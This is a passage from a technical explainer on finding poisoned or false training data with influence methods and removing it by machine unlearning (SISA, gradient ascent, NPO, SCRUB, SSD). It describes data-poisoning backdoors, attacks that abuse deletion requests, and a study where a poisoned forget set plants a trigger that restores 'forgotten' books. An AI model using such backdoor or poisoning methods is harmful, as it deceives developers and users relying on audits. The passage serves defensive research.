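The last factor in the formula is the gradient of the loss on the training example *z*, which measures how strongly that example pushes on each weight. *H* is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of *H* estimates how far each weight would move if *z* were removed. Weights barely move where the loss curves sharply, because the other examples hold them in place, but they move a long way where it is nearly flat. The first factor, the gradient of the loss on the query, converts this movement into a change in the query's loss. A large positive score means that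 the model would be less likely to give the wrong output without *z*.

Suppose a model has two weights that don't interact. A training example has a gradient of (1, 1), and the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. Removing the example would move the first weight by 0.1 and the second by 10. A query that depends only on the first weight therefore gets a score of 0.1, and one that depends only on the second gets 10. Without the Hessian, both scores would be 1.

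The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 49 quintillion entries, or about 200 million terabytes at four bytes each. This is too large to store or invert, so researchers approximate it. The crudest method leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly. K-FAC, a more accurate method, treats each layer separately and represents its part of the Hessian as a product of two small tables. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million weights and would need a trillion entries, but the two small tables have only two million between them. Anthropic's *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* used a refined version, EK-FAC, on models with up to 52 billion weights.

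The theory behind the formula assumes that training stopped at a minimum of the loss, where the surface curves upward in every direction. Developers rarely train neural networks long enough to reach such a point, and the surface around the final weights is often flat or curves downward in some directions. The usual numerical fixes make the formula computable but change what it estimates. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the actual effects of removing or reweighting the examples.

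The formula estimates the effect of removing a single example, but removing one poisoned document changes little while hundreds like it remain. The scores can therefore understate the importance of each example in a group that causes harm collectively.

### Delta-Influence

Li and colleagues found that ordinary influence scores are poor at identifying poisoned data. They planted 500 images with a small patch and a false label in CIFAR-10, trained a classifier, and used EK-FAC to estimate each training image's influence on one misclassified test image. The images it flagged included only two thirds of the poisoned ones, and more than 97% of the flagged images were clean.

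Their own method, Delta-Influence, also starts from a single affected test example, but measures how each training example's influence changes when the query changes. It pairs the misclassified image with a random label, and also blurs, rotates or recolours it. Poisoned examples influenced the original query because they linked the trigger to the attacker's label. Once that link is broken, their influence drops. Clean examples show no consistent change. If *g_j* is one such transformation, the change for training example *i* is

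$$\Delta(i,j) = \mathcal{I}(z_i, g_j(z')) - \mathcal{I}(z_i, z')$$

A clean example's influence may drop sharply for one transformation by chance, but rarely for nearly all of them. The algorithm therefore flags an example only if its influence falls below a threshold for all but a few transformations.

In the patch experiment, changing the labels exposed more of the poisoned images than changing the pictures did, but it also flagged more clean images by mistake. Changing only the labels exposed 97.5% of the poisoned images, and only 4.0% of the flagged images were poisoned. Changing only the pictures exposed 68.9%, and 14.4% of the flagged images were poisoned. Changing both exposed 99.1%, and 17.6% of the flagged images were poisoned.

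Li and colleagues compared Delta-Influence with five other detectors. The table gives the results for the patch backdoor in CIFAR-10. The last column is calculated from the two percentages and the 500 poisoned images.

| Detector | What it looks for | Poisoned images found | Share of flags that are correct | Images flagged, out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | A class whose internal activity splits into two groups | 94.9% | 2.2% | about 22,000 |
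| Spectral signatures | Outliers in the internal activity of each class | 88.3% | 3.6% | about 12,000 |
| Frequency analysis | Fine patterns typical of artificial triggers | 72.3% | 8.0% | about 4,500 |
| TRAK | High influence, by a different approximation | 93.6% | 1.9% | about 25,000 |
| EK-FAC | High influence on the affected image | 67.1% | 2.8% | about 12,000 |
| Delta-Influence | Influence that collapses when the query changes | 99.1% | 17.6% | about 2,800 |

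The Delta-Influence paper compared detectors on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar image collection with 100 categories. The three attacks used either a patch, an invisible pattern spread over the whole image, or a subtle alteration that leaves every label correct. A detector succeeded if the attack worked less than 5% of the time after retraining without the flagged images. Delta-Influence succeeded in all six settings, while the next best detectors, EK-FAC and activation clustering, succeeded in three.

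More than four fifths of the images it flagged in the patch experiment were still clean. But a person can look through 2,800 images in a day or two, which isn't realistic for 25,000, and can throw out the clean ones if the trigger is visible. Using more affected test images also helps. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, the share of correct flags for the patch rose from 49.0% with one affected test image to 66.7% with five, and barely changed with ten.

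In one setting, the share of poison found was a poor guide to whether retraining would end the attack. Against the alteration with correct labels on CIFAR-10, Delta-Influence found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, yet retraining without the flagged images ended the attack. When Li and colleagues instead removed the other 80.6%, the attack still worked every time. Only a few of the poisoned images caused the damage, and Delta-Influence had flagged them.

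In the same setting, starting the trace from a poisoned training image instead of a misclassified test image failed to remove the attack, though it worked on CIFAR-100. A developer who finds a tampered photograph in an audit should therefore first use it to reproduce the error, for example by putting the same patch on a new photograph, and then start the trace from the misclassified image.

These results come from image classifiers with at most 50,000 training images, and Li and colleagues tuned the detectors' thresholds on a small validation set. A developer facing an unknown attack may not have suitable validation data.

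### Tracing the behaviour of language models

Language models have far more training data than classifiers, and their faults are harder to pin down. A classifier's error is one wrong label, while a chatbot's tendency to flatter or be malicious can show up in many different answers. Influence scores for a single answer tend to be higher for training text with similar wording.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, measured how training examples influence a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait, such as "evil", rather than a single answer. They fine-tuned open models with 7 and 8 billion weights on datasets in which half the examples were bad, for instance insecure code or harmful medical advice. Training on such narrow data can make a model malicious on unrelated topics. They then ranked the examples by influence, removed the highest-ranked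 ones and retrained. Concept-based ranking reduced the trait most on all four datasets.

The method took as long as ordinary influence functions, about 1,160 seconds for 1,000 examples. A simpler version, which only measures how strongly each training example activates the chosen direction, took 57 seconds and often did about as well. At those speeds, scoring 260 million documents would take almost ten years with the full method and less than six months with the simple one. With a few hundred GPUs, the simple version could finish in a day.

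In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) searched a production dataset, the 378,341 preference pairs used to train OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They compared internal activity in a similar way and ranked all the pairs for about $30 of computing time. A gradient-based method would have cost $320, and having a language model judge every pair would have cost $500. Retraining without the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced the harmful behaviour they were tracing by 63%. They knew which dataset to search because the copy of the model saved before preference tuning hardly showed the behaviour. Any developer who keeps such copies can narrow the search in the same way.

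Some methods do more than rank whole examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces unwanted answers to particular phrases within a training document, which would let a developer cut a passage instead of discarding the document. FAR.AI, one of the organizations behind *Concept Influence*, says in a summary that the paper's techniques can detect data that plants hidden triggers, even without prior knowledge of the backdoor. This could help because the other methods normally can't start tracing until somebody has seen the model misbehave.

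The evidence for pre-training data is weaker. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each test, they removed every sentence with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact, and trained a second model on the remaining data to confirm that the first had learned the property from those sentences. They then checked whether influence functions applied to the first model identified the removed sentences. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the property itself.

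To limit computation, they scored a sample of 5 million sentences instead of the whole corpus. A developer looking for a few hundred poisoned documents can't do this, since most of them would fall outside the sample.

For false or outdated facts, a keyword search is a sensible first step. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work on models with 7 and 35 billion weights in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another study they cite, a standard keyword ranking was better than influence functions at finding text that states a given fact. A keyword search can still miss part of the cause, because models sometimes recall a fact that no training sentence states directly, and may infer it from related facts.

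### Errors in the forget set

The number of bad examples that a developer can safely miss depends on the type of damage and the removal method. The effect of clean examples in the forget set depends mainly on the method. Li and colleagues tested five removal algorithms on the images flagged by Delta-Influence. Retraining from scratch and continued training on the retain set removed the poison and kept accuracy high. SCRUB, which raises the model's error on the forget set, and selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights most important to that set, also removed the poison but lost a lot of accuracy. The fifth algorithm failed to remove the poison.

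Retraining without 2,300 clean photographs does little harm, because the model still has about 47,000 others to learn from. An algorithm that works against the forget set also tries to remove what the model learned from those clean photographs, and so damages knowledge the model needs. Developers should therefore check the flagged examples by hand before using such an algorithm, but they can tolerate many false alarms if they plan to retrain.

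Sometimes the developer has only excerpts or paraphrases of the bad examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, tested whether unlearning still works with such copies, using the open language model Zephyr-7B and text about hazardous topics such as biological weapons. They masked a random share of the tokens in one set of copies, had the model rewrite the text in another, and in a third had it rewrite the text with a watermark, a statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text.

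Wang and colleagues tried two common methods: negative preference optimization, which treats the forget-set text as a rejected answer, and representation misdirection, which scrambles the model's internal response to it. Both worked about as well with rewritten and watermarked text as with the originals. Both also tolerated masking of up to about 30% of the tokens, but forgetting became noticeably worse beyond that. Their explanation is that the words that drive the forgetting carry the core meaning and mostly survive in the copies.

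This is encouraging for false claims and outdated facts, where the meaning is the problem. If an article names the wrong prime minister, a paraphrase of it will too. It is less encouraging for backdoors, which depend on an exact trigger. Randomly masking 30% of tokens leaves a three-token trigger intact in only about a third of the copies, and a paraphrase may drop it altogether. Wang and colleagues studied natural imperfections and did not test backdoors.

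### Unlearning without the forget set

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* describes RELOAD, a method for cases where the bad examples are no longer available, perhaps because somebody deleted them as soon as they were found. RELOAD needs the retain set and one thing saved from the original training, the gradient of the loss over all the training data at the final weights. This gradient contains one number per weight, so it takes up about as much space as the model.

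The total loss is a sum over examples, so the gradient for the missing examples follows by subtraction:

$$\nabla \ell(F) = \nabla \ell(D) - \nabla \ell(D \setminus F)$$

RELOAD takes one step that raises the error on the forget set. It then finds the weights most specialized for those examples, resets them to new starting values, and trains the model on the retain set until it recovers. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, corrected accuracy stayed high even when developers had identified only 10 of the poisoned images.

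With this method, developers still have to find the bad examples and separate them from the retain set. They also have to compute the gradient before anyone deletes the data. For a language model's pre-training corpus, computing it at the final weights would require another pass through all the text and nearly as much compute as the original training. The evidence on language models is so far small in scale. RELOAD made Llama-2-7B forget 1% of a set of fictional authors in eight minutes and improved its other answers. At 5% or 10%, the model still forgot the authors, but its general performance did not recover.

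### Forget sets that outsiders can influence

A company that lets users withdraw their data or report bad answers gives them some control over the forget set, and attackers can abuse that control.

An attacker can simply request the deletion of data that the model was never trained on. *Unlearn and Burn* (2024) showed that such requests can badly damage a model's accuracy if the developer doesn't check them, because the unlearning algorithm removes something the model learned from legitimate data. The developer should confirm that each requested example is in the training set. The match should be exact, since an attacker can make false examples look very similar to real ones. A paraphrase of a training example would fail this check, so the developer should first find the original.

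Attackers can also increase the computation needed for deletion. Some unlearning methods make a quick approximate update for each request and retrain from scratch when the accumulated error exceeds a limit. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, showed that users who contribute deliberately altered data and later withdraw it can make the error reach this limit much sooner. On a set of handwritten digits, the number of requests between retrainings fell from 72 to 19, and across four datasets it fell by 67% to 94%. The altered data left the model's accuracy almost unchanged, so ordinary tests did not reveal the attack.

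The experiments used simple linear models, not deep networks. To protect a model, developers can reject training examples with unusually high influence or make the model less sensitive to any single example. However, some honest examples also have high influence and would be rejected, and less sensitive models tend to be less accurate.

A third danger is data that does harm only after other data is removed. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes contributors who supply poison together with examples that hide its effect. After the model passes its safety tests, the contributors ask the developer to delete the examples hiding the poison. Retraining from scratch offers no protection, because the poison is still in the retain set. Developers therefore need to repeat their tests for backdoors after every removal. It would also make sense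 to review everything else the requester contributed.

Requests to remove real training data can do damage even when they look honest. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) points out that a model may get worse after perfect retraining because it has less data, and that an attacker can choose the requests that hurt most. It hypothesizes that a large number of ordinary requests may dilute the effect. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack on language models that requires only the normal request form, without planted data or access to the model's internals. The harm comes from carrying out the request correctly. Checking requests is therefore not enough, and developers should also compare the model's performance before and after each removal.

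Unlearning can itself plant a backdoor. In *Forgetting to Forget*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of a forget set so that a language model would appear to forget a collection of books but recover them when a trigger was present. On a 0-to-100 scale of word-for-word recall, the original model scored 99.7, while the unlearned model scored 0.02 without the trigger and 90.7 with it. The poisoned model did about as well on general tests as a model unlearned with a clean forget set.

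In this experiment the attacker did the unlearning, so the main risk is to people who download a model that somebody else claims to have cleaned. Shang and colleagues recommend that publishers of such models test for recovery with various triggers and disclose the results. No test can cover every possible trigger, so a developer who relies on the removal would do better to carry it out in-house, using a forget set it has checked.

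## How the removal algorithms work

Once the forget set is ready, a developer can train the model further or change its weights directly. Further training can use the remaining data (the retain set), train the model against the bad examples, or do both. In the formulas, ℓ(θ; *F*) is the average loss of a model with weights θ on the forget set, and ℓ(θ; *D* \ *F*) is its average loss on the retain set.

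### Training in shards

Developers who plan for deletions before training can do exact unlearning with a fraction of the usual computation. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced a scheme called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). It splits the data at random into *S* equal parts, or shards, and trains a separate model on each, without exchanging gradients between them. The models then vote on every new input. Each training example influences only the model trained on its shard, so a developer who deletes one has to retrain only that model, with about 1/*S* of the original computation.

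Saving copies of each model during training shortens the retraining a little more. Each model trains first on one slice of its shard, then on two, and so on, and the developer saves a copy before adding each slice. To delete a photograph in the fourth slice, the developer resumes from the copy trained on only the first three. Almost every deletion still requires repeating the late stages, which train on the most data, so slicing speeds up a single deletion by a factor of at most 1.5 on average, however many slices there are.

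The savings vanish when there are many deletions scattered over the data. Suppose the developer deletes *K* examples at random positions in a dataset of *N*. Any one shard escapes with probability (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*. Taking the deleted examples and the escaped shards off the total leaves, on average, this many examples to train on again:

$$N - K - N\left(\frac{S-1}{S}\right)^{K}$$

For the 50,000 photographs of the backdoor example and 20 shards, this gives:

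| Photographs deleted | Photographs to train on again | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,499 | 5% |
| 10 | about 20,050 | 40% |
| 60 | about 47,640 | 95% |
| 100 | about 49,600 | 99% |

Removing the 100 tampered photographs that an audit would find therefore requires almost complete retraining. *Machine Unlearning* estimates that sharding helps only up to about three deletions per shard. It also suggests grouping data that people are likely to withdraw into the same few shards. A developer worried about poisoning could similarly keep each supplier's data together, so that one bad supplier corrupts only one model.

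Models trained on small shards are less accurate. With more than 20 shards, accuracy fell by over 5 percentage points even on simple tasks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a single model's five best guesses included the correct label 92.9% of the time, and voting among the shards' models lowered this by 16 points on average. The gap shrinks if every shard's model starts from one pre-trained on public data, but then the developer can't use the shards to remove bad public data.

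Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, point out that SISA does not work for models that have already been trained. Storing many copies of a language model is also expensive, so some researchers apply the idea only to small modules that they add during fine-tuning.

For corrective unlearning, SISA has the same weakness as retraining from scratch, because each of the 20 shards would still hold about 20 of the 400 undetected tampered photographs.

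### Training on the retain set

The simplest way to change a finished model is to continue ordinary training without the forget set:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta;\, D \setminus F)$$

Fine-tuning on the retain set relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they are no longer trained on. It uses the forget set only to identify which data to leave out. This usually changes the model too little, because the model already fits the retain set, so the gradients are small and nothing pushes it away from the bad answers. Kurmanji and colleagues found that the method performed poorly in tests on removing bias. If some tampered photographs remain in the retain set, further training also reinforces the backdoor.

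One variant adds a penalty on the size of the weights, as *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) describes:

$$\min_\theta\; \ell(\theta;\, D \setminus F) + \gamma \sum_i |\theta_i|$$

The L1 penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force. Training on the retain set counteracts this pull for the weights that the retain set depends on. The other weights shrink, including some that served only the forget set.

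*Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) proposes two methods that change only the last *k* layers of the network. The first, EU-k, resets those layers to random values and trains them from scratch on the retain set. The second, CF-k, continues training them from their current values. Both save computation because gradients have to travel only part of the way back through the network. However, bad data also changes the early layers, which these methods leave as they are. Goel and colleagues tested this by swapping the labels of some photographs between two classes, training a network on the result, and then trying to remove the influence of the mislabelled photographs. Changing only the last layer removed just a small fraction of that influence. A larger *k* removes more but takes more computation, and when *k* covers the whole network,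 EU-k is the same as retraining from scratch.

The same paper explains why a repair method may have to teach the model something. Suppose annotators swapped the labels of half the photographs in each of two classes. A large network can memorize all these labels, so it scores close to 100% on its training data but only about 50% on new photographs. Deleting the swapped half leaves a smaller dataset with correct labels, and a network retrained on it does much better than chance. A method that only erases what the network learned from the bad half can't match that, because the network never learned to tell the two classes apart.

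### Pushing against the forget set

Gradient ascent uses the bad examples themselves. It takes the ordinary training step and reverses its sign:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta;\, F)$$

Gradient ascent needs only the model and the forget set, and each step makes the forget-set answers less probable. It is meant to undo training by running it in reverse, which would work only if the developer retraced the original steps in the opposite order. Starting from the finished weights, gradient ascent may pass close to the retrained model, but it doesn't stop there.

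An ordinary training step raises the score of an answer with probability *p* with a force proportional to 1 − *p*, so training slows as *p* approaches 1. Gradient ascent lowers the score with the same force, which grows as *p* falls. Because the loss, −log *p*, has no upper limit, the model can keep changing long after it has stopped giving the answer. The same weights support everything else the model does, so it soon produces gibberish.

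In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark in which a language model first learns facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. When the task was to forget 1% of the data, the result was best after the sixth step and then got rapidly worse, a decline they call catastrophic collapse. A developer could stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would predict the right moment.

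Gradient ascent also gives the model no information about the right answer. If there are only two possible labels, moving away from the wrong one is enough. Goel and colleagues found that methods that push away from the forget-set labels worked well on medical scans labelled as showing a tumour or not. With ten labels, pushing a tampered dog photograph out of the attacker's category still leaves nine possible labels.

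### Protecting the rest of the model

Most methods for language models therefore add a second term that preserves the model's other abilities. They minimize a sum of the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where μ sets how much the retain term counts. Gradient difference is the plainest case, gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set:

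$$\min_\theta\; -\ell(\theta;\, F) + \mu\,\ell(\theta;\, D \setminus F)$$

The abbreviation GD is unreliable here, because some papers use it for gradient difference and others for fine-tuning on the retain set alone.

The retain term doesn't have to cover the whole retain set. *TOFU* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, used no more retain examples than forget examples in each pass. For models pre-trained on web text, *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) used a sample of a public web collection. But such a sample protects only the abilities it exercises, and the forget term still has no lower limit, so the total can keep falling while the model gets worse. In small synthetic experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the model collapsed under gradient ascent even with a retain term.

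Another way to avoid the runaway is to train towards a substitute answer. For each question *x* in the forget set, the developer chooses a new answer *ỹ* and minimizes its loss:

$$\min_\theta\; -\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x \in F} \log p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)$$

Some methods train the model to give a substitute answer on the data it should forget. This loss can't go below zero, so training settles down. For a classifier, the substitute may be a random wrong label. SalUn also uses random labels but updates only the weights that matter most for the forget set. For a language model, the substitute is often "I don't know", and the usual failure is that the model also gives this answer to other questions. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), one model trained this way to forget 5% of TOFU scored zero for general usefulness, even with a retain term.

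A developer who knows the correct answers can use them as the substitutes, and the model then learns them directly. But supplying those answers may be impractical for thousands of documents. Gradient ascent and the methods derived from it need only the bad text, whereas model editing needs the correct fact for each edit.

### Teachers and students

Several methods compare the model's whole output with that of another network, the teacher. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the teacher gives the possible answers the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and the student gives them *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the divergence is

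$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

It is zero when the two outputs agree and grows without limit as the student stops giving an answer that the teacher considers likely.

In SCRUB, the method of Kurmanji and colleagues, the teacher is the original model and the student starts as an exact copy of it. Write *d*(*x*) for the divergence between their outputs on input *x*. Training minimizes

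$$a \cdot \underset{x \in D \setminus F}{\text{avg}}\, d(x) \;+\; b \cdot \ell(\theta;\, D \setminus F) \;-\; \underset{x \in F}{\text{avg}}\, d(x)$$

where *a* and *b* are fixed weights. The first two terms keep the student close to the teacher, and to the labels, on the retain set. The last term drives it away from the teacher on the forget set. When Kurmanji and colleagues optimized all three terms together, the loss oscillated. SCRUB therefore alternates between a pass over the forget set and a pass over the retain set, and ends with several extra passes over the retain set to repair the damage.

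When records are deleted for privacy, a very high error on them can reveal the deletion. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore added a rewind step, which returns to the saved copy of the model whose error on the forget set is closest to its error on similar examples it never saw. A developer who is removing wrong labels doesn't need this step.

The forget term of SCRUB doesn't distinguish the right answer from other wrong ones. Suppose there are three possible labels, and the original model sees a tampered photograph of a dog:

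| Model | Aeroplane (the attacker's label) | Dog | Frog | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Student A | 2% | 96% | 2% | 3.76 |
| Student B | 2% | 2% | 96% | 3.76 |

Students A and B score the same, although only A is repaired. The student may favour the right label because of what it learned from clean photographs of dogs, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

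SCRUB has a further problem if the forget set is incomplete. The undetected tampered photographs are in the retain set, where the teacher and the dataset both give them the attacker's label. Both retain terms therefore train the backdoor back into the student after every pass that weakens it.

The "bad teacher" method uses two teachers. On the retain set, the student imitates the original model, and on the forget set it imitates a network with random weights that has never learned anything:

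$$\min_\theta\; \underset{x \in D \setminus F}{\text{avg}}\, \text{KL}(p_{\text{original}} \,\|\, p_\theta) + \underset{x \in F}{\text{avg}}\, \text{KL}(p_{\text{random}} \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

Both terms have a minimum of zero, so minimizing them doesn't make the model diverge. But the method trains the model to give random answers on the forget set, which conflicts with restoration. *RULER* (2026) applied a version with only the random teacher, and true labels for the retain set, to a small network for tabular data. The model passed the checks on its outputs, but inside the network the method pushed the forgotten records further from the retained ones than four other approximate methods did when removing 1% of the data.

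Representation misdirection uses a random target too, but inside the network. If *h*(*x*) is the model's activity at a chosen layer, **u** a fixed random direction and *c* a constant, it minimizes

$$\underset{x \in F}{\text{avg}}\, \lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2 + \mu \underset{x \in D \setminus F}{\text{avg}}\, \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{original}}(x) \rVert^2$$

It updates only three layers, so it takes little computation. But because it trains the model toward noise, it is better suited to hazardous knowledge, which should disappear, than to false claims, which the model should replace with the truth.

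### Two methods called KL

Papers on language models use the name "KL" for two different methods. *TOFU* uses it for gradient ascent with a divergence as the retain term:

$$\min_\theta\; -\ell(\theta;\, F) + \underset{x \in D \setminus F}{\text{avg}}\, \text{KL}(p_{\text{original}} \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

This method trains the model to keep its original next-token predictions on retain-set text. Because it compares predictions for every possible next token, it constrains the model more tightly than ordinary training does. The forget term is still plain gradient ascent. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* reports that this combination left Llama-3.1-8B with a usefulness score of only 36 out of 100 after forgetting 5% of TOFU, compared with 60 for a more stable forget term with the same retain term.

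Rezaei and colleagues instead use "KL" for a method that maximizes the divergence from the corrupted model on the forget-set text:

$$\max_\theta\; \underset{x \in F}{\text{avg}}\, \text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{corrupted}}) - \mu\,\ell(\theta;\, D \setminus F)$$

Like SCRUB's forget term, this method trains the model away from the corrupted answers without training it toward any others. It also applies to every token of the forget-set text, including the grammar and any true statements around the false one. Rezaei and colleagues found that both this method and gradient ascent did better when the forget set was reduced to only the false facts.

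### Negative preference optimization

The more stable forget term came from Zhang and colleagues. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is preference tuning with only a rejected answer, the forget-set text, and no preferred one. Let *r* be the current probability of the bad text divided by its probability before unlearning began. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\underset{F}{\text{avg}}\,\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

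where β is a positive constant. Differentiating gives the gradient that gradient ascent would use, multiplied by a factor:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \underset{F}{\text{avg}}\left[\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

At the start *r* is 1, so the factor is also 1 and NPO's update is the same size as gradient ascent's. As the bad text becomes less likely, the factor falls towards zero.

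Suppose a model has learned from planted documents that the capital of Australia is Sydney, gives that answer with a probability of 80%, and needs a single token to write it. With β = 1, the push on the answer's score changes as follows:

| Probability of "Sydney" | *r* | NPO's factor | Push under gradient ascent | Push under NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 8% | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
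| 0.8% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The push under gradient ascent is 1 − *p*, and NPO multiplies this by the factor. When the model has almost stopped saying "Sydney", gradient ascent pushes about five times as hard as it did at the start, and NPO pushes a tenth as hard. For a simple one-layer classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

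The constant β controls how early the factor shrinks as *r* falls. At *r* = 0.1, the factor is 0.02 with β = 2 and 0.89 with β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

NPO can run on the forget set alone, although developers usually add a retain term. Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find that this term improved forgetting as well as the model's other answers. They suspect it preserves grammar and the usual form of an answer, so NPO changes mainly the specific facts. Giving the retain term too much weight made forgetting worse again.

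The NPO loss has no term that rewards the correct answer, such as Canberra for the capital of Australia. On TOFU, models unlearned with NPO gave fluent but wrong answers about the invented authors, which is harmless there because a model that had never read about them would also have to guess. If a model knew the truth before the corruption, the right answer may still be in its weights and return once unlearning weakens the false one. Rezaei and colleagues found that NPO often restored such facts, while gradient ascent and their KL method mostly replaced one wrong answer with another.

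Later methods refine the loss. SimNPO corrects it for text length, and others apply it only to the tokens that carry the unwanted content.

### Editing the weights directly

Some methods change the weights by a calculation, without training the repaired model at all. One is subtraction. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model further on the bad data, notes how each weight moves, and moves the original weights the opposite way:

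$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \kappa\,(\theta_{\text{bad}} - \theta)$$

Here κ sets the size of the correction. Subtraction doesn't need the retain set, but it also removes anything useful that the copy learned from the bad text, such as its vocabulary or style.

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) instead looks for individual weights that serve mainly the forget set. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, measure how important weight *i* is to a set of examples by its average squared gradient:

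$$I_i(F) = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x \in F}\left(\frac{\partial \ell(\theta;\, x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{2}$$

Squaring the gradients keeps those with opposite signs from cancelling out. If one example's gradient for a weight is 3 and another's is −3, the average gradient is 0, although both examples depend on the weight. The average of the squares is 9. Near the end of training, this average approximates the curvature of the loss for that weight, which would take far longer to compute exactly.

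Setting every weight that matters to the forget set to zero would ruin the model, since almost every weight matters at least slightly. SSD therefore compares each weight's importance for the forget set with its importance for the data in general. It shrinks the weight only if the ratio exceeds a threshold τ:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\!\left(\frac{\lambda\, I_i(D)}{I_i(F)},\, 1\right)\theta_i \quad \text{if } I_i(F) > \tau\, I_i(D)$$

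All other weights stay as they are. The constant λ makes the shrinking gentler, and the limit of 1 ensures that no weight grows.

Take a network with three weights, a threshold of 10 and λ = 1:

| Weight | Value | Importance, forget set | Importance, all data | Ratio | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.04 |
| C | −1.20 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 600 | −0.002 |

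Weight A is almost as important to the rest of the data as it is to the forget set, so SSD leaves it unchanged. SSD shrinks B to a fifteenth of its value and reduces C almost to zero. With λ = 10, B would shrink only to 0.40 and C to −0.02.

SSD uses the full dataset *D* for the comparison because a small forget set hardly changes the average. The developer can compute the importances for *D* once after training, store one number per weight, and discard the data. SSD then needs only those numbers and the forget set.

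This comparison is also why SSD can work when most of the bad data is undetected. Suppose a weight links the white patch to the attacker's label, and its squared gradient is 1 for each of the 500 tampered photographs and 0 for the rest. Its importance is 0.01 averaged over all 50,000 photographs and 1 averaged over the forget set, whether the forget set holds 50 tampered photographs or all 500. The ratio is 100 in either case, so SSD shrinks the weight. Because SSD doesn't train on the retain set, the undetected photographs there can't reintroduce the backdoor.

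The method fails when no small group of weights is responsible. Goel and colleagues found a few weights with ratios as high as 800 in a backdoored network, but no ratio reached 200 in a network trained on swapped labels. They concluded that confusion between two classes is spread over many weights that the network also needs for other purposes.

### How Potion improves on SSD

In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) attribute much of the accuracy that a model loses under SSD to errors in the importance estimates. SSD divides a weight's importance for the forget set by its importance for all the data, so a tiny error in the denominator can change the ratio greatly. Suppose a weight has a true importance of 0.001 for both sets, but the estimates are 0.002 for the forget set and 0.00001 for all the data. The ratio is then 200 instead of 1, and SSD shrinks a weight that it should have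 left alone.

Potion replaces the squared gradient of the loss with a measure of how much each weight affects the size of the model's output. If ‖*f*(*x*)‖ is the length of the output vector for input *x*, the importance of weight *i* for *N* examples is

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \lVert f(x_k;\theta)\rVert}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

This formula doesn't use the labels. An earlier variant of SSD used the square of the output's length. By the chain rule, squaring multiplies each example's contribution by twice the length of its output. If a weight affects the lengths of two outputs equally, an output of length 10 counts ten times as much as an output of length 1. Without the square, they count the same. In a simulation by Schoepf and colleagues, the unsquared version produced fewer extreme importance values.

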